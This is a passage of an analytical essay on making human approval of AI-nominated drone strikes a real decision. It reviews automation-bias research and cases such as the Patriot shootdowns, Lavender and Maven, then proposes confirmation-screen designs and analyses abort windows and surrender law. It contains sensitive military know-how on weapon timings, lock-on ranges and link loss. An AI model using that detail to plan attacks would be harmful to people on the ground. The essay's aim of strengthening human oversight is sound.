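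Cadets know more about AI than most people their age and get training in making decisions with it, so the results may show that training works. They may also show that West Point attracts people who trust their own judgment. In either case, the cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, without fatigue or a commander pressing them to kill the target.

The larger experiments come from Israel, where *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested people on a close copy of an AI system that the military uses for targeting. According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel in its two experiments showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of human judgment even when the machine deserves trust. They were more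 willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information closed the gap.

This is the best evidence against the claim that soldiers simply obey the computer. Shereshevsky notes that legal scholars have repeated that claim so often, with so little testing, that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He asks readers to treat a single study with caution.

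However, people can trust software less than a colleague and still trust both too much. A group that approved nine of every ten strikes recommended by a colleague and eight of ten recommended by software would show algorithm aversion, but could still be approving most of the wrong ones. The comparison also does not show whether detailed explanations helped participants spot bad nominations or only made them more comfortable with the software. Testing that would require an experiment that planted errors and counted how many the participants caught.

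Surveys of officers' opinions are even weaker evidence of whether operators judge or merely approve. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what shapes trust in AI among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but an officer who expresses healthy doubts in a survey may still approve an attack without questioning it when tired.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew, believing it was heading for them, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

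Horowitz and Kahn describe these losses as a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification went wrong, standing practice favoured the automated settings, and operators had learned to trust the software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so nearly everything a crew saw on the screen was friendly and even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill somebody.

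The second loss is more instructive for a confirmation rule. According to *Army of None*, by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, the battery was keeping its launchers on standby when the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was still set to fire automatically, so it launched as soon as they were ready. The missiles could not have launched without that order, but the officer who gave it was not approving an attack on any particular target.

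Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, include Army and Navy air defence among their case studies and warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users into "crucial and even obvious errors". The Army's Patriot crews were defending themselves against what looked like fast missiles, so their case is a poor guide to how an operator would judge one person walking along a track. It is more useful for understanding how institutions can shape their operators' decisions. If the training, default settings and time available all favour accepting the machine's judgement, a vigilant operator has little chance of making a difference.

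### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The most serious allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rated how likely residents of Gaza were to be members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks of the war officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. One described having had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

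The sources also said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred names, found the system about 90 percent accurate, and then given broad approval to use its lists. At that rate, up to 3,700 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. Checking that a target is male would catch almost none of the men listed by mistake.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one, and described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

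Kahn and colleagues side with the military on how long decisions took. Citing December 2024 reporting by The Washington Post, they write in a footnote that the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. But this is compatible with much of the officers' testimony, since commanders who accept a low level of confidence send reviewers more wrong names and can also tell them not to spend long on each one.

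Neither side has published the data that would settle the matter, such as how long each reviewer spent and what share of names they rejected. The officers are anonymous, and their 20-second figure is an estimate from memory covering one period of the war. But six people with direct experience gave detailed accounts against the interest of their own army, and a rule that analysts must check each target is not evidence that they did. The figure is best treated as credible testimony about how some officers worked in some weeks.

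A staff shortage is unlikely to explain reviews as short as the officers described. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours, or one week's work for five people. A hundred analysts could have spent a full hour on every name in about 46 working days. If the reviews were that short, it was probably a choice to work faster. They would still have formally satisfied a confirmation rule, since an officer approved each strike on a named person.

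Kahn and colleagues report that US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data and uses computer vision to identify targets, in the 2026 war against Iran. Information that once took hours or days reached senior commanders in minutes, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. In earlier use by the 18th Airborne Corps, twenty people with Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those two thousand were presumably finding and sorting information, so the smaller staff does not prove that anyone reviewed targets carelessly. But fewer people had a chance to notice a mistake, and there are no public figures on how long the remaining staff looked at targets or how often they refused them.

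### When people overrule the machine

Outside the military, people may be more likely to rely on computers too little than too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, cites a 2025 systematic review that found under-reliance more common than over-reliance. In the study's own experiments, people missed 3.9 percent of their chances to benefit from the computer's help, and the computer misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where it could have.

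When an operator distrusts the software, the consequences depend on what it recommends. If it recommends a strike and the operator refuses, an enemy soldier may escape and later kill someone. If it warns that a person seems to be surrendering and the operator ignores the warning, a protected person dies at once. An army that uses software to block unlawful attacks therefore needs operators to be sceptical when it recommends a strike and receptive when it warns against one, which is difficult under time pressure.

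In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The recorded data showed the airliner climbing, while members of the crew, expecting an attack, reported that it was descending towards them.

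People have also caught software errors that could have led to catastrophe. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles. The Ukrainian operators who stopped attacking a soldier near Bakhmut and dropped him a note are a smaller example, though they were correcting their own attack, not a machine's.

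Petrov had reasons beyond the satellite data to doubt the warning. Five missiles were too few to make sense as the start of a nuclear war, ground radar showed nothing, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. Many drone operators would have only the software's label and the video the software used to produce it.

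## How to design confirmation so that it is a real decision

Few drone operators will have independent evidence like Petrov's, so the screen and procedure have to give them information to judge by and enough time to use it. Researchers have tested several ways of doing this, but mostly on civilians making harmless choices. Kahn and colleagues note that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in the military, so these results only suggest what would work with soldiers.

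### Video before the label

An army could hide the software's classification of a person until the operator has made their own. When the software finds a person, the screen centres on them without a box, a label or a confidence score. The operator watches for a fixed time, then records whether the person is a lawful target, a protected person, or impossible to classify. The label appears after the operator answers. Some forensic examiners work in a similar order, recording what they see in a crime-scene sample before they look at the suspect's. Hiding the label adds no time, and the watching takes perhaps 20 seconds, which a careful operator would have spent anyway.

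Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions, because they interrupt a quick, habitual response and make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and replace it. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong a quarter of the time. Some people decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they pressed a button.

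When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49 percent of the time. People who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away did so 8 percent of the time, and people using a forcing design 27 percent. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three forcing designs did about equally well. Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no difference to accuracy, presumably because people who resist bad advice also reject some good advice. That trade-off may be acceptable for weapons, since wrongly approving an attack is worse than wrongly refusing one.

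Having people decide before they see the machine's recommendation, however, does not reliably stop them from deferring to it. Participants in the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues answered before they heard the robot, and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. In the first experiment, those who changed their answer rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100 beforehand and 48 afterwards, so they followed the robot while still unsure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that experts are also influenced. When pathologists could see an AI's estimate of the share of tumour cells in tissue, they moved their own estimates about halfway towards it on average, whether or not that made them more accurate. The effect was stronger under time pressure.

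An army could require operators who first answered "protected" or "cannot tell" to point to something they had missed in the picture before they could switch to approving the strike. They could switch to a refusal without giving a reason. Nobody seems to have tested this rule.

Operators have to be able to answer "cannot tell" before they see the AI's label, and that answer has to mean that the drone does not strike. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people declined to judge about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and about 1 percent of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy raised the second figure only to 7 percent. An operator who sees the label first may therefore never admit that the picture is too poor to judge.

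Even with the label hidden, the operator knows how the software classified each person if the screen shows only people whom it has nominated. To prevent this, the army would have to mix in people the software had not nominated. If they made up a quarter of the people shown, the operator would have a third more people to review.

Warnings, by contrast, should appear at once, for example when the software detects raised hands. Some evidence suggests that a plain warning works. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. A short, well-timed warning cut the share of choices that followed the chatbot from 71.7 to 53.7 percent.

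### Reasons, identification and contrary evidence

There is poor evidence that making operators type a reason before they approve a strike helps. *AI Watchdog* also tested a version of the warning that people had to answer in writing, and it did no detectably better than no warning. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Writing may take attention away from the message, or people may use the reply to justify what they already meant to do, but neither explanation has been tested. The paper also cites a 2026 study of decisions about mental health emergencies in which forcing designs failed to offset a biased AI.

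Requiring operators to type a reason also encourages them to build a legal case for the strike, a habit Holder saw in the Uruzgan crews. An operator can type "armed male, hostile area" in five seconds, and that description would fit thousands of people.

Positive identification is a better requirement because it makes the operator examine the image. To approve an attack, the operator has to touch the thing on the screen that makes the person a lawful target, such as a uniform or a weapon they are firing. This takes about six seconds. The law lets armies attack enemy soldiers because of who they are, even while they sleep, so armies would probably reject some proposals' demand for hostile conduct when the target is in uniform. When someone has no uniform or other sign of belonging to the enemy's forces, the operator can usually judge only by conduct, and carrying a rifle along a track is not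 enough.

Operators may need help applying the rules on who may be attacked, as well as reading the image. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. They caught 82 percent of mistyped numbers and about 77 percent of numbers from the wrong row or column, but just 31 percent of errors they could find only by applying the definitions they had been given. A drone operator may likewise notice that the software has picked out a fence post but miss that the man beside it is too badly wounded to fight. A few fixed on-screen questions about the person's hands, movement and wounds might help.

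Explaining why the software chose someone could make operators more likely to approve its mistakes. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, both right and wrong. People relied less on the wrong answers when the AI gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, in which a partial explanation reduced reliance on wrong suggestions. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar.

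The screen could instead show the evidence against the nomination. According to *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), most forcing designs still explain only the machine's choice and give people nothing to help them weigh the alternatives. For the person on the track, the screen could list an enemy soldier, a farmer with a shotgun and a friendly scout as possibilities, with the evidence for and against each.

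Asking operators to think of the counter-evidence themselves is simpler than showing it to them, but probably less effective. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* reports an experiment with police professionals in which brief prompts to look for disproof did not directly reduce bias, though they made the officers' planned next steps more objective. Operators can read counter-evidence in perhaps ten seconds. Finding it is harder, because software that sees only the video has no independent information to check its identification against. The useful facts will often come from other sources, such as the last reported position of a friendly patrol or the distance to an occupied farmhouse.

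### Refusal and the authority to refuse

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject the AI's figures. Half of their participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and the other half only had to mark it as wrong. The first group rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The same pattern would still be a problem for an army, because its operators would approve more wrong strikes.

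Refusing should therefore take no more effort than approving. Both buttons should be the same size and need the same number of presses, and the operator should not have to explain a refusal on the spot. If the army wants reasons, it can ask for them at the end of the shift. Silence should count as refusal, as it does under any real confirmation rule. These measures add no time to the procedure.

The chain of command is the larger obstacle to refusing. American soldiers have a duty to refuse orders that clearly violate the law of war, but an operator watching blurry video will seldom see anything clearly illegal. Operators need permission to refuse because they are unsure, without having to prove that the strike would be a crime.

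A commander may disagree with an operator's refusal, and may know something the operator does not. The commander could watch the same video, go through the same steps and personally approve the strike, which keeps the confirmation rule intact. Passing the nomination to other operators until one approves it would weaken the rule. If each operator wrongly approves one bad nomination in ten, and their mistakes are independent, a bad nomination shown to three operators in turn has a 27 percent chance of being approved. A refused nomination should be resubmitted only with new evidence.

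The existing guidance does not go this far. Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous systems may have to run "at human speed" and that users must understand both the system and the place where they use it. In Defina's view, earlier decisions, such as those made during development, cannot substitute for control at the point of use. Defina cites a June 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which calls for much the same combination of limits and human supervision that the ICRC proposed to states a year later.

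The Pentagon's directive is more specific about equipment and training. Interfaces must clearly show the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Each service must certify that it has trained its operators to exercise appropriate judgment, and must periodically review that training so that operators know what the system can and cannot do under realistic conditions, including enemy interference. But the directive does not expressly give operators the right to refuse a target.

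A drone that always waits for an operator skips the senior review, so officials don't have to check that its interface and training allow appropriate judgment. The services must still do their own testing and training, but the officials never have to look at the confirmation screen of the weapons that depend on it most.

### Pace, second approvers and planted targets

A limit on approvals per hour addresses hurried reviews and growing queues, but operators may start to treat a limit of twenty as a target. It also doesn't stop an operator from rushing through a hundred nominations and approving only nineteen. A limit on reviews is better. The software would hold back nominations once an operator had been busy for more than about 70 percent of the past hour, and the weapon would not accept an answer in less than a set time.

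There is little direct evidence for either limit. Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. The 30-second wait in Buçinca's experiment reduced reliance on bad advice. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which a forced delay did not stop people from missing things that rarely appear. A pause gives people time to look, but some will wait it out without looking.

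Requiring a second approver may do little to prevent errors if that person already knows what the first one concluded. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which more than 90 percent of the required checks took place but only about 1 percent were fully independent. In most of them, the second nurse already knew what the first had found, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors.

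People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes two aviation studies in which pairs noticed no more autopilot failures than individuals. In simulations of a chemical plant, people checked the automation less when they had a partner, and in one simulation the pair together checked about as much as one person alone.

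The second approver should watch the unmarked video without knowing the first one's answer, and the drone should strike only if both approve. If each wrongly approves one bad nomination in ten and their mistakes are independent, only one in a hundred gets through. But both are watching the same poor picture, so their mistakes will often coincide. If the second approver repeats half of the first one's errors, five in a hundred get through. Because the two work at the same time, the second check adds hardly any delay, but it doubles the number of operators.

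Planted false targets counter boredom, since operators tend to miss errors they rarely see. Airport screening systems already insert images of guns and bombs into X-rays of real bags, and regulators in many countries require it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). For a drone operator, the planted items would be recorded clips of people nobody should attack, such as a soldier with raised hands or a farmer carrying a spade.

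Becker and colleagues tested whether extra targets help people find real ones. They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, and only one screen in ten contained a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed 50 extra screens with a T into the 250 real ones and told the students afterwards whether they had found it. They also took about a quarter of a second longer on screens without a T, in addition to the time spent on the extra screens. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the extra screens showed that kind. An army would therefore have to know what its software's mistakes look like and use test cases that resemble them, rather than rely on clips of actors surrendering in sunshine.

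Clips in a live system create a danger that baggage screeners do not face, because an operator who suspects that the person on the screen is a recording may approve the strike carelessly. The system therefore has to count any approval of a clip as a serious failure and reveal the clip immediately afterwards. If one nomination in ten is a clip, the operator's workload rises by about a ninth, but the army learns how many wrong nominations each operator catches.

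### The drone over the farmland, second by second

The loitering munition has been in the air for 20 minutes and can fly for about ten more. It is circling a kilometre from the track when its software flags the person with the long gun as a match. The times in this procedure are estimates that an army would have to test.

| What the operator does | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Looks at the wide picture, about 175 metres across, for other people | 8 |
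| Looks at the close picture, about 17 metres across, for hands, weapon and clothing | 15 |
| Answers "lawful target", "protected" or "cannot tell" | 4 |
| Reads the software's label and the evidence against it | 10 |
| Touches what identifies the person as a lawful target | 6 |
| Approves, refuses or keeps watching | 2 |
| **Total** | **45** |

The wide picture shows one person in a field, with a tractor at the edge. In the close picture, the operator can make out a long coat and a gun on one shoulder, but no helmet or uniform, and answers "cannot tell". The system then shows its label, "human figure with a rifle", beside the facts against attacking. The gun is not pointing at anything, there is a farmhouse 300 metres away, and nobody has reported enemy troops on this track. The operator has nothing to touch in the picture that would identify a soldier, so the screen offers only "refuse"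 and "keep watching".

The operator keeps watching and brings the drone round for a better angle. If the person turns in at the farmhouse, the operator refuses the strike. If the person climbs into a trench and joins two others in helmets, the operator can start again with a better picture, and would then approve a strike on that one person. A second operator answers the same questions on another screen. The approval should lapse within seconds if the drone does not dive, and another check close to impact is desirable because the person may surrender in the meantime.

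Someone on foot walks about 60 metres during a 45-second review, and the drone can keep them in view throughout. With ten minutes of battery, it has time for 13 such reviews. One operator who is busy 70 percent of the time could do 56 an hour. Only a swarm would need a large staff. At twelve nominations a minute, it would need 26 people on duty, including the second approvers.

In some situations, such as an assault on the platoon's own trench, the operator does not have 45 seconds. The army could then shorten the procedure to the close picture, one answer and one press, which takes about 14 seconds if the operator looks at the picture for eight. The label is the best thing to leave out, because the software is useful for finding the person and has already done that. Its warnings would still appear.

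### Whether crews would switch it off

Soldiers under fire tend to drop whatever slows them down, and experience elsewhere suggests that they would do the same with a confirmation step. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where the second nurse's signature had become "performative at best", partly because there were too few people and too little time. One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole check on an unchanged dose, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An operator who has seen forty correct target nominations in a row will feel much the same about the next one.

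Friction also has drawbacks. Participants in Buçinca's experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse, as well as doctors' fatigue from seeing too many alerts. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, notes that researchers have mostly tested these measures within single sessions, so nobody knows whether they still work after a month, let alone after a month in combat.

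Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist in Milan, told Communications of the ACM for its article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that professionals in high-stakes fields may put up with friction that would make ordinary users give up. Some soldiers also start out wary. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical advice in the military, found that participants often questioned whether a robot understood morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. These are self-reports, however, and a tired operator may behave differently.

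Crews have little reason to remove measures that take no time, such as hiding the label, making the approve and refuse buttons look alike, and treating silence as refusal. Relying on these is the best defence against removal, and the manufacturer can build them in so that crews cannot switch them off from a menu. Crews are more likely to remove the steps that do take time, and a fixed short version for emergencies is safer than leaving each crew to invent its own.

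Crews can avoid even a confirmation procedure that nobody can switch off by choosing another weapon. A platoon that finds the loitering munition too slow may send an FPV drone, whose pilot picks targets without a confirmation screen, or call for mortar fire, which involves no check of individual targets. If the full procedure leads soldiers to use those weapons instead, it may cause more civilian deaths than it prevents.

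An army could settle much of this in exercises by giving tired operators under simulated attack a known share of wrong target nominations. It could then compare the full procedure, the 14-second version and a bare approve button on speed and errors caught. If the full procedure caught no more errors than the bare button, the crews would be right to want it removed.

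## Surrender between approval and impact

Suppose the person with the long gun joins two soldiers in helmets in a trench, and the operator of the drone over the farmland follows the full procedure and approves a strike on that one person. The drone turns in from a kilometre away. Twenty seconds later the person climbs out, puts the gun on the grass and raises both hands. The approval was sound when the operator gave it, but the drone is now about to kill someone who has surrendered.

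A confirmation rule does not by itself prevent a strike on a protected person, because someone can become protected a second after the operator approves the strike, by surrendering or being wounded by another weapon. The danger depends on the time between approval and impact, and on whether the operator can still see the person and abort.

### From a rifle shot to a drone that homes alone

A rifle bullet covers 300 metres in about 0.4 seconds. Nobody can call it back, but hardly anyone surrenders in that time. The soldier has to decide again before the next shot, and so renews the approval every few seconds without any rule requiring it.

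The situation on the ground can change while a missile is in flight. A Hellfire, the American missile that Reaper drones carry, needs about 25 seconds to reach a target several kilometres away. It steers towards a laser spot that a crew member keeps on the target. In *Cleared hot*, an article for the US Air Force, Thompson describes two ways to stop such an attack. Before release, the controller who works with the ground troops can call an abort, and the crew must then wait for a new clearance. After release, the controller can order the crew member to move the laser to a place where the missile will not endanger civilians. Thompson does not mention surrender, but moving the laser would also spare a soldier who surrendered.

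The pilot of an FPV drone can watch the target and steer the drone away until about a second before impact, unless the radio link fails on the way down.

Some loitering munitions let the operator watch and abort while software flies the final approach. The maker of the Switchblade advertises such a "wave-off" feature. If the link fails, the operator can no longer watch or abort, and some munitions continue to the target.

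Drones that home in on a target by themselves are designed to continue the attack without an operator. Velhan reports in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 metres and can hit soldiers as well as equipment after the operator has lost control. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers say their Tyuvik drone strikes by itself once an operator has determined the target.

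Ukraine is now buying this capability to a common standard. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes trials in which each drone had to lock onto a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and finish the attack with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of seven manufacturers passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. The published criteria did not include calling a drone off, though the trials could easily have added an attempt in which the pilot had to abort.

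CSIS found that the distance at which such software can recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions. An FPV drone flying at 20 metres a second, a plausible speed, would cover those distances in 15, 50 and 100 seconds. CSIS also found that Ukrainian operators could override the autonomous functions, but they need a link to the drone to do so.

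The operator of Ukraine's automated interceptor for Shahed drones can cancel an attack at any time, according to První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026), but a Shahed has nobody aboard who could surrender.

### What an abort can save

Let T be the time to impact, R the time the operator needs to notice a surrender, decide and send the abort, and L the final period in which no abort can work. Assume that the person surrenders at some point during the flight and that every moment is equally likely. The share of the flight in which a new surrender can still save the person is then:

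(T − R − L) / T

If the result is negative, the share is zero.

For the drone over the farmland, assume that T is 60 seconds, which means an average speed of 60 kilometres an hour. The assumed R is 7.5 seconds: four to notice, two to decide and 1.5 for the command to reach the drone and take effect. The assumed L is 1.5 seconds, because a drone 25 metres from its target may not be able to turn aside. The share is then 51/60, or 85 percent. If jamming cuts the link 20 seconds before impact, L becomes 20 and the share drops to 54 percent. None of these inputs was measured. R might well be twice as long for a tired operator, which would lower the 85 percent to about 73.

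The same model gives rough figures for the other weapons. For the missile, the assumed R is 10 seconds, because the abort order passes through a controller, and the assumed L is 5 seconds, because the missile needs time to turn. An FPV pilot is already steering, so R is 3 seconds and L is 1.5. The assumed speed is 20 metres a second for both the FPV and the drones that home in on their own.

| Weapon | Can the operator watch and abort? | Time to impact | Final period when surrender comes too late | Share an abort can save |
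|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle at 300 metres | No | 0.4 s | 0.4 s | 0% |
| Laser-guided missile from several kilometres | Yes, by moving the laser | 25 s | 15 s | 40% |
| Piloted FPV, last 500 metres | Yes, by steering away | 25 s | 4.5 s | 82% |
| Loitering munition with a working link | Yes | 60 s | 9 s | 85% |
| Same munition, link lost 20 s before impact | Only until the link fails | 60 s | 27.5 s | 54% |
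| Drone homing alone from 500 metres | No | 25 s | 25 s | 0% |
| Drone homing alone from 2,000 metres | No | 100 s | 100 s | 0% |

Weapons are better compared by their final periods than by the percentages, because a slow weapon scores well partly by giving people more time to surrender. The rifle scores zero, yet it is the least dangerous weapon in the table to someone who has just surrendered. A munition with a working link has a final period of nine seconds whether it flies for one minute or three. For a drone that homes in on its own from two kilometres, the final period is a hundred seconds, about eleven times as long, and every extra metre of lock-on range lengthens it.

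Surrenders probably cluster shortly before impact, however, because someone who does not know about the drone has no reason to raise their hands until they hear it coming. If a person first hears the drone 15 seconds before impact and is equally likely to surrender at any moment after that, an abort can save them only if they surrender in the first six seconds, which happens 40 percent of the time. If the link fails five seconds before they hear the drone, an abort can't save them at all.

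The model also assumes that the operator can see the surrender. Through the munition's 10-degree lens, a raised arm is less than two pixels thick until the drone is about 370 metres away, 22 seconds before impact. While the link lasts, this matters little, because a person who surrendered earlier will probably still have both hands up. But if the link fails 20 seconds before impact, the operator has had only two seconds to notice the hands, decide and abort, and the 54 percent falls to nearly zero. The operator could come close to 54 percent only by keeping the narrow, one-degree picture on the person for the whole approach.

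### What "becomes apparent" requires after launch

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack when a problem becomes apparent continues after the operator approves the strike. An operator who sees raised hands on live video and can still abort the strike must do so. It is harder to say how "becomes apparent" applies when nobody is watching the target.

On a narrow reading, the duty to cancel an attack demands nothing of a person who is not looking, because nothing can become apparent to them. An army could then avoid the duty by switching off the screen after each approval, which can't be right. The ICRC closes most of this gap with the duty to gather information, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to collect it up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. The ICRC also takes the duty to cancel as evidence that instructions given in advance are not enough on their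 own. Brehm (2019) argues more strongly in *Targeting people*, a policy note for the British organisation Article 36, that an attacker "must be in a position" to assess the expected civilian harm and to stop an attack that would cause too much of it.

On this view, an operator who turns to the next nominated target as soon as the drone dives has failed in a duty if the video feed is still working, but not, at least at that point, if jamming has cut it off.

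These arguments are mainly about civilians, but the person climbing out of the trench is a soldier. Soldiers have to rely more on Article 41, which protects anyone whom the attacker should recognise, in the circumstances, as hors de combat. It is unclear whether the circumstances include the attacker's choice of a weapon that nobody can watch. They should when the army had a working camera and did not use it. When the army had a real military reason for the weapon, such as heavy jamming, an operator who could not see the surrender has a good defence.

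Choosing a weapon that cannot be called off may itself be a failure of precaution if civilians are nearby. The ICRC argues that precautions may require a weapon that allows intervention, so an officer attacking in a village with two equally effective munitions should choose the one an operator can call off. As before, the rule does little for a soldier in open country. Armies also routinely and lawfully use rifles, mortars and most missiles, which cannot be aborted either.

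For soldiers, the remaining argument is the ban on denying quarter. One discussion question in the ICRC's *United States, Surrendering in the Persian Gulf War*, part of a casebook for teaching the law of war, is whether a method that makes surrender almost impossible is equivalent to denying quarter. The casebook gives no answer. A single drone that homes for 25 seconds does not make surrender impossible, since the soldier could have surrendered before the operator approved the strike. An army that cleared trench after trench with drones that nobody could call off, and had nobody nearby to take prisoners, would come much closer to doing so.

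If an operator approves a strike on three soldiers and one of them puts up both hands as the weapon dives, the other two are still lawful targets, but the warhead will probably kill all three. The rule against making a surrendered soldier the object of attack does not clearly settle whether the strike may continue, because it is aimed at the others. An army could settle the question by ordering operators to abort and approve a new strike once the three have separated.

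What is feasible also changes as armies buy better weapons. In October 2026, Militarnyi's *USA* (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin and the US Army had redirected a GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket, after launch and hit a moving target with it for the first time. A rocket that can be given a new target in flight could presumably also be diverted to an empty field, if someone is watching the original target. An army that owns such rockets will find it harder to argue that it could do nothing after launch.

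### The soldier who surrenders too late

The opposing view is that anyone who surrenders at the last moment accepts the risk, whatever the weapon. Its best-known statement is in the Pentagon's 1992 report to Congress on the Gulf War, which the ICRC's casebook reprints. The Pentagon was defending an assault in which the 1st Infantry Division broke through Iraqi lines by using ploughs to fill the trenches with sand, sometimes with soldiers still inside.

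According to the Pentagon, there is a gap in the law on precisely when a surrender takes effect. A surrender must be offered when the opponent can receive the offer and act on it. A soldier who fights until the last possible moment therefore "assumes certain risks". The attacker may not see the surrender, may not recognise it in the confusion, or may be unable to halt the assault.

*Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) reaches a similar position from a study of state practice. Buchan proposes asking whether the person performed a positive act that clearly showed they were leaving the fight, whether the opposing force could reasonably be expected to discern it in the circumstances, and whether the person submitted unconditionally. A soldier who raises both hands one second before a drone hits would fail the second condition.

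That seems right about the last second, but the argument covers much less of a drone's flight than it appears to.

The Pentagon's reasons depend on what the attacker could see and stop. They applied to tank crews charging a trench, but an operator who can see the soldier clearly and abort the strike can recognize an offer of surrender and act on it. By the Pentagon's reasoning, the operator must then accept the offer, because the report also states that an army may not refuse a surrender once the soldier has communicated it.

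Saying that a soldier accepted a risk also assumes that the soldier had a choice. The Iraqis in the trenches could see the tanks coming. Coalition forces had encouraged them to surrender before the ground offensive, and many did so during the assault. The soldier at the farm may not know that the drone exists until ten or fifteen seconds before it arrives, and so would have had no reason to surrender earlier. In that case the soldier has not gambled on a late surrender, though this does not make the attack unlawful.

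The argument also fails for the wounded, who do not have to signal anything. If a mortar round knocks the person unconscious half a minute after the approval, they have not fought to the last moment in the hope of surrendering. The only question in that case is whether the operator could have seen what happened and stopped the drone.

### Keeping an operator involved until impact

The simplest remedy is for the operator to keep watching the person until the drone hits, with a finger near the abort button and no new nominations on the screen. If the operator approves a third of the nominations and watches each approved strike for 60 seconds, the average time per nomination rises from 45 to 65 seconds, and the rate falls from 56 nominations an hour to about 39.

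An operator who has just approved a strike may not be the best person to look for reasons to stop it. The second operator could watch only for raised hands, a dropped weapon, a wound or a newcomer. Either operator should be able to abort without asking permission. In Thompson's account the abort order comes from the controller, and each extra person in the chain adds to R.

A commander may also ignore a warning that the target is surrendering. A US Navy board found that the captain of the frigate *Nicholas* ordered helicopters to fire on Iraqi soldiers on oil platforms during the Gulf War despite reports that some appeared to be surrendering, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Copters Told to Fire on Iraqis Who Appeared to Surrender* (1991). The captain also withheld the reports from senior commanders. The board recommended only a mild censure.

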